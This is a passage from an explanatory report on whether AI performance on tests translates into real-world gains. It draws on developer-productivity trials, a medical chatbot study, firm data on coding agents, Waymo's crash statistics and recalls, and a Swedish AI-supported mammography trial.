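Most companies will have people use a system rather than let it work alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of use in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers working on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or prohibit AI tools.

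Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the study, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. A company that relied on its staff's impressions could therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. The result applies to experts working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools, and novices or people using newer tools might benefit more.

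METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers returning from the original study needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

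METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each by hand, and AI cuts four of them to two hours each but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 32% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of those four tasks, the measured saving is only 11%.

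A fixed task avoids this problem. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is evidence that newer models help more, at least on that task, but the pilot had no group working without AI.

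Faster work isn't always proportionally more valuable. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven METR staff did their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but considers the true productivity gain much lower because people use AI for extras they would otherwise skip. If someone builds an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but would have spent at most two hours on it, the real gain is one hour, not nine.

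METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. They reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. Such reports are weak evidence because the developers' own estimates in 2025 were mistaken.

### Members of the public with medical chatbots

A system that does well alone may also do badly when ordinary people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations. Each person had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them one of three chatbots or let them use any source they liked.

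| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those who used other sources. Many gave the chatbot incomplete descriptions or missed the right suggestion in its reply. For example, if 60% of users described their symptoms fully, the chatbot gave 95% of them the right answer, and 60% of those recognised it, only 34% of all users would end up with the right answer. Raising the chatbot's accuracy to 100% would increase that to only 36%.

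The chatbots were from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a situation, and people who are actually ill may take more care. But the researchers found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people, so a developer needs to test a newer chatbot with real users to find out whether it has solved the problem.

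### Will the gap close by itself?

Lee thinks AI has changed law and sales less than programming because people are hard to simulate, and expects the gap to last. Programming languages have exact rules, so a model can practise in the same conditions it will face at work. Few other professions offer that, so Lee, unlike many people, doesn't expect AI to massively disrupt them in 2027 or 2028.

The chatbot trial and METR's judgement tasks both fit this argument. The main evidence against it is that models are also improving at ordinary office tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. In mid-2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half, and in 2025 at more than 70%. The improvement was broad and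 steady, rather than sudden and limited to a few kinds of task. But the study covered only written tasks that a language model could attempt, so it leaves out most of the contact with other people that Lee has in mind.

Others think the main cause of the gap is slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a technology spreads only as fast as organisations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange production. On this view, the benefits of AI will come as companies reorganise, even if the models stop improving.

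Software companies are a useful test because Lee considers the gap between training and work very small in programming. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work records from 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or never. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code changes for review. The number of tasks and projects the firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

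Chen and Stratton trace much of this to code review. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. O'Reilly quotes similar data from the software company CircleCI. CircleCI's customers ran 59% more automated builds and tests, but the median team's activity on the main version of its software fell by 7%.

A technology can have little effect on a firm's output even when its training closely resembles the work, which is evidence for slow adoption. Firms can hire more reviewers or automate part of the review. But reviewers also had more to correct, so part of the problem may be the quality of AI-written code, which reorganising the firm won't fix.

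Business surveys and national statistics can't easily show whether benchmark results carry over to real work. A survey that asks companies whether AI has affected their operating profit doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the share answering yes can stay flat while the gains at those companies grow rapidly. It also relies on managers' opinions of what caused a change in profit.

National figures for output per hour would probably show a very large effect from AI, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed. If AI saved a fifth of workers 5% of their time, output per hour would rise by about 1%. Spread over three years, that is about a third of a percentage point a year, which would be hard to detect among the usual changes. A sudden rise would be equally hard to attribute to AI, because investment, layoffs and the business cycle also affect productivity.

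Better evidence would come from new companies that organise their work around AI from the start. If they soon outperform older rivals in law or sales, slow adoption was probably the main obstacle. If they run into the same difficulties as those rivals, Lee's explanation becomes more likely.

### When a ranking means more than a score

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The reason to keep them, according to the Max Planck Institute essay, is that systems often rank in the same order on a new test even when their scores change.

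One reason is that a harder test usually lowers every system's score. Chance also affects a comparison less when both systems answer the same questions. Suppose system A gets 85% of 1,000 questions right and system B gets 80%. Only A is right on 70 questions, and only B is right on 20. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 points if each system had answered a different set of 1,000 questions.

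*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* provides recent evidence for Hardt's view. Some of its tasks came from records of real work and others from older benchmarks. The 25 entries scored an average of 10.7 points lower on the benchmark tasks, but their scores on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.99. About 96% of pairs of entries ranked in the same order on both.

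A change in the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On the revised *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.6 Sol completes 30.3% of tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash completes 29.5%, but with partial credit GPT-5.6 Sol scores 48.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash scores 58.9%.

Rankings that include people are much less reliable than rankings of AI systems alone, because people and AI systems lose points for different reasons. Suppose system A scores 85% on an exam, system B scores 80% and the staff score 75%. At work, both systems lose 20 points because they miss facts that nobody wrote down, while the staff know those facts and lose only 2. A still beats B, 65% to 60%, but the staff are now ahead of both with 73%.

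### Running a trial on real tasks

A buyer can avoid many of these problems by testing the system on the buyer's own work.

1. Sample real tasks. Choose them at random from recent work, before anyone considers how easy they are to grade, and don't show them to the developer. Add extra examples of rare but important kinds, and report those separately. The system and the staff should get the same files and background information, and be able to ask the same questions.

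2. Assign the tasks at random to a person alone, the system alone, or a person using the system. Nobody should be able to withdraw a task after learning which group it is in. With 200 tasks in each group, the standard error of the difference between success rates of 80% and 70% is about 4.3 points, so smaller gaps need more tasks. The people should be the ones who will use the system in practice. In a Harvard Business School study that O'Reilly describes, AI helped 78 workers equally with ideas for unfamiliar tasks, but those whose skills were far from the subject still did 13% worse than experts at carrying them out.

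3. Blind the graders. Experts should judge the finished work without knowing who or what produced it. The benchmark GDPval does this for work from 44 occupations, according to *ShellBench* (2026). Someone should first remove signs of the source, such as a model's usual formatting. Two graders should judge some of the same items independently, to measure how much of the difference in scores could be noise.

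4. Count all the staff time, including writing instructions, checking and correcting. Suppose a task takes a person an hour. With the system, it takes 5 minutes to write the instructions, 20 to check the result and another 50 to redo the work if it is bad. If 30% of the results are bad, the average is 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 40 minutes. If 70% are bad, it is 60 minutes and the system saves nothing.

5. Compare all three groups on both quality and time. The results might look like this:

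| | Acceptable results | Staff minutes per task | Staff minutes per acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 60 | 71 |
| System alone | 65% | 5 | 8 |
| Person with system | 90% | 40 | 44 |

The system alone is clearly worse than the staff, but in this example the company should still buy it for the staff to use. The 8 minutes for the system alone would be a real saving only if bad results did little harm, because finding the 35% that are unacceptable takes the checking already included in the third row.

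## The checks applied to self-driving cars and breast-cancer screening

Few learned systems have both a measured human baseline and a long record of real use. Waymo's driverless taxis have both, and so does software that helps Swedish radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays).

### Waymo's crash rate and the drivers it is compared with

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault and whoever was hurt.

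| Outcome of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

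The human baseline is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

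The weighting by district matters more, at least in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the whole urban area without weighting and found a human rate of 1.27, or about 1.87 after the same correction for unreported crashes. Compared with 1.87, the rate for Waymo's cars there would be 64% lower instead of 90% lower. Waymo has a good reason to weight by district, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts, but the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

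### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that American insurers fund. They read the reports that driverless-car companies had to file on collisions between July 2021 and December 2024, including very minor ones, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was about 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

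These judgements are subjective, but only very large mistakes would change the conclusion. Waymo would have had about 203 crashes at the human rate, so it would match that rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo collisions they considered too minor to report. Both studies also rely on Waymo's published mileage, but the company would have to have overstated it threefold to produce this result.

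The reduction varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76% for Phoenix and 35% for San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven too little there for a reliable comparison.

Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, but a company's cars could have a reassuring mix and still crash often.

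### Too few miles to judge deaths

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The national rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If there are no deaths at all, the rule of three gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

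At the end of June, Waymo was 3.7 million miles short of 275 million. It has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed that total in early July.

That does not settle the question, because the calculation holds only if nobody has died. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries and does not report them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes through the end of 2024, but that period covers less than a fifth of the miles.

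The national rate is also a poor baseline for city streets. According to Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, they would have only a 1.7% chance of being involved in one or none, so a count that low would be good evidence that they are safer. A count of two would be weaker evidence, since equally dangerous cars would have two or fewer 6% of the time.

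Even if Waymo's cars prevent 80% of fatal crashes, they had about a one in three chance of being in two or more by June. This may be why Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

### Attention, empty seats and remote help

Waymo's advantage most likely comes from constant attention. Its cars don't get drunk, tired or distracted, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. The types of crash fit this explanation. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, from 169 to 88. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so much of the remaining risk may be beyond its control.

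Constant attention should give a self-driving car less of an advantage over sober, alert drivers than over the average driver. Nobody records how many miles sober, alert drivers travel, so their crash rate is unknown. If impaired and distracted drivers cause half of all injury crashes, removing those crashes but keeping all the miles leaves about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, still nearly three times Waymo's rate. This rough estimate favors sober, alert drivers because it still counts the miles driven by impaired and distracted drivers.

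Newer cars don't explain much of the difference either. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its service had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

Part of the reduction in injuries is unrelated to driving skill. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. But empty seats can't be the main explanation, because airbags also deploy in empty cars, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries. Waymo's cars can also get information from remote staff in unusual situations, so the crash figures are for a service that includes some human help.

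### School buses, floods and closed lanes

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still extended. Waymo describes the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The recall covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced or worsened the fault, in which case tests of the earlier software could not have revealed it.

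The recall may not have solved the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a later incident on 12 January, along with similar ones involving school buses in Austin. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new software had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

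Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, so a crash rate would not reveal this fault. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, a company whose cars make 100 illegal passes has a 99% chance of injuring nobody, so regulators have to count the illegal passes. People also drive past stopped school buses, and showing that Waymo's cars do this more often would require the human rate per stopped bus.

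Other recalls concern unusual road conditions.

- In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.
- In June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covered up to 3,871 vehicles.
- In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as reported by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

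These faults look like gaps in coverage, since floods, roadworks and police officers directing traffic are rare and varied. They may also reflect a change in conditions as Waymo moves onto faster roads. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, and its five cities get very little snow, so the 82% reduction does not show how safe the cars are in either setting. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only roads that the company has mapped in advance.

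A power cut poses a different difficulty because it puts many cars in an unusual situation at once. Suppose 500 cars each request help from remote staff every two hours, and each request takes a minute. Four or five people can handle that. If the traffic lights go out and every car requests help every five minutes, the company needs 100 people, and cars may block junctions while they wait. Testing one car at one junction with its lights out would not reveal this problem.

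Self-driving cars that stop unexpectedly could also cause crashes among other drivers. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, just as police records leave out human drivers whose vehicles nobody hit. But if the cars often braked for no reason, other drivers would probably run into them more. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into them 40% less often than into cars driven by humans, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more.

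The evidence supports the claim that, up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless service had fewer injury crashes per mile on ordinary streets in its five cities than the average for human drivers in the same areas. An independent count with audited mileage would overturn this claim if it found that Waymo's rate on those streets was at least as high as the human rate, but a single terrible crash would not.

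### A trial of radiologists with AI

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's national screening programme. The MASAI trial, led from Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

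In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The researchers also counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

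| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of cancers found at screening follow from the sensitivities. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it. In both groups, about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women had a false alarm. Radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings, about 1.1 per woman instead of two.

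The trial mainly aimed to check that less reading did not let more cancers through. The researchers had decided in advance that the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method narrowly passed, because the top of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the fall from 93 to 82 interval cancers as a benefit, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

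MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it, so it does not show that the AI alone is superhuman. The reduction in reading implies that roughly 120 of every 1,000 mammograms had the top score, while only about 8 of every 1,000 women had a cancer that anyone found. If the software had recalled every woman with the top score, it would have caused more than 110 false alarms per 1,000 women. A higher cutoff would cause fewer false alarms but miss more cancers, and the trial did not test one.

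Consistency is a plausible source of the improvement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Software does not lose concentration, and its score can direct a second reader to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Radiologists may also look more carefully when they see a high score. The trial introduced the scores and the marks together, so it can't separate their effects.

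### Are the extra cancers the ones that matter?

Screening aims to prevent deaths and spare women harsher treatment, and the number of cancers found is a proxy for those goals. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer early helps if it would have become dangerous, but finding one that would never have caused harm, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment.

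The higher sensitivity does not settle this question, because any extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity. If the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement over 73.8% would therefore have occurred even if screening with AI had avoided no interval cancers.

The types of cancer found are more reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. But some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. The next round of screening could provide better evidence. If AI mainly detected cancers earlier,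 radiologists should find fewer cancers in that round among women who had AI-supported screening in the previous one.

### Other countries and other scanners

MASAI's human baseline does not seem unusually weak. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme, which also uses two readers, detected 69.9–71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, close to the 73.8% in MASAI's standard group.

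Studies without random assignment have found similar gains. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper cites one in which detection rose by 17%, while reading workload fell by 34% and false positives by 32%, and another in which detection rose by 18%. These studies are weaker evidence than MASAI because the women or radiologists may differ between the groups, but the similar results are encouraging.

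Norwegian researchers tested two versions of the AI on past mammograms and found that the newer one was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found, but not those they had missed. It gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after radiologists found nothing, the share stayed at about 45%.

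The newer version's AUC was 0.928, and three other AI systems tested in Norway scored between 0.921 and 0.928. The researchers suggest that AI alone may be close to its maximum accuracy. Another possibility is that the test limits all of the systems' scores. It counts a cancer only if radiologists found it or it appeared before the next screening, so detecting a slower-growing cancer counts as a false positive.

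MASAI used mammography machines from only one manufacturer, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). A clinic with different machines should therefore first run the software without using its results in patient care. If the clinic screens 10,000 women a year, only about 80 will be diagnosed with breast cancer by the next screening. The standard error of the software's measured sensitivity will then be about 4.5 percentage points, so a moderate decline could take years to notice. A change in the share of mammograms that get the top score would show up much sooner. If that share is normally 12%, its standard error for 10,000 mammograms is only 0.3 points, so a rise to 15% would be obvious within months.

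In one Swedish trial, radiologists using the AI system Transpara found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with 44% less reading. Their specificity was the same, and their interval cancer rate was at most 18% higher at 95% confidence. A recount of the trial's records that found no difference in detection would overturn this result. The result should not be extended to other clinics if a similar trial on other machines found clearly more interval cancers with AI. To test whether the AI alone is superhuman, researchers would need to record which women it would recall by itself, follow up everyone it flagged, and compare its sensitivity with the radiologists' at the same rate of false alarms.
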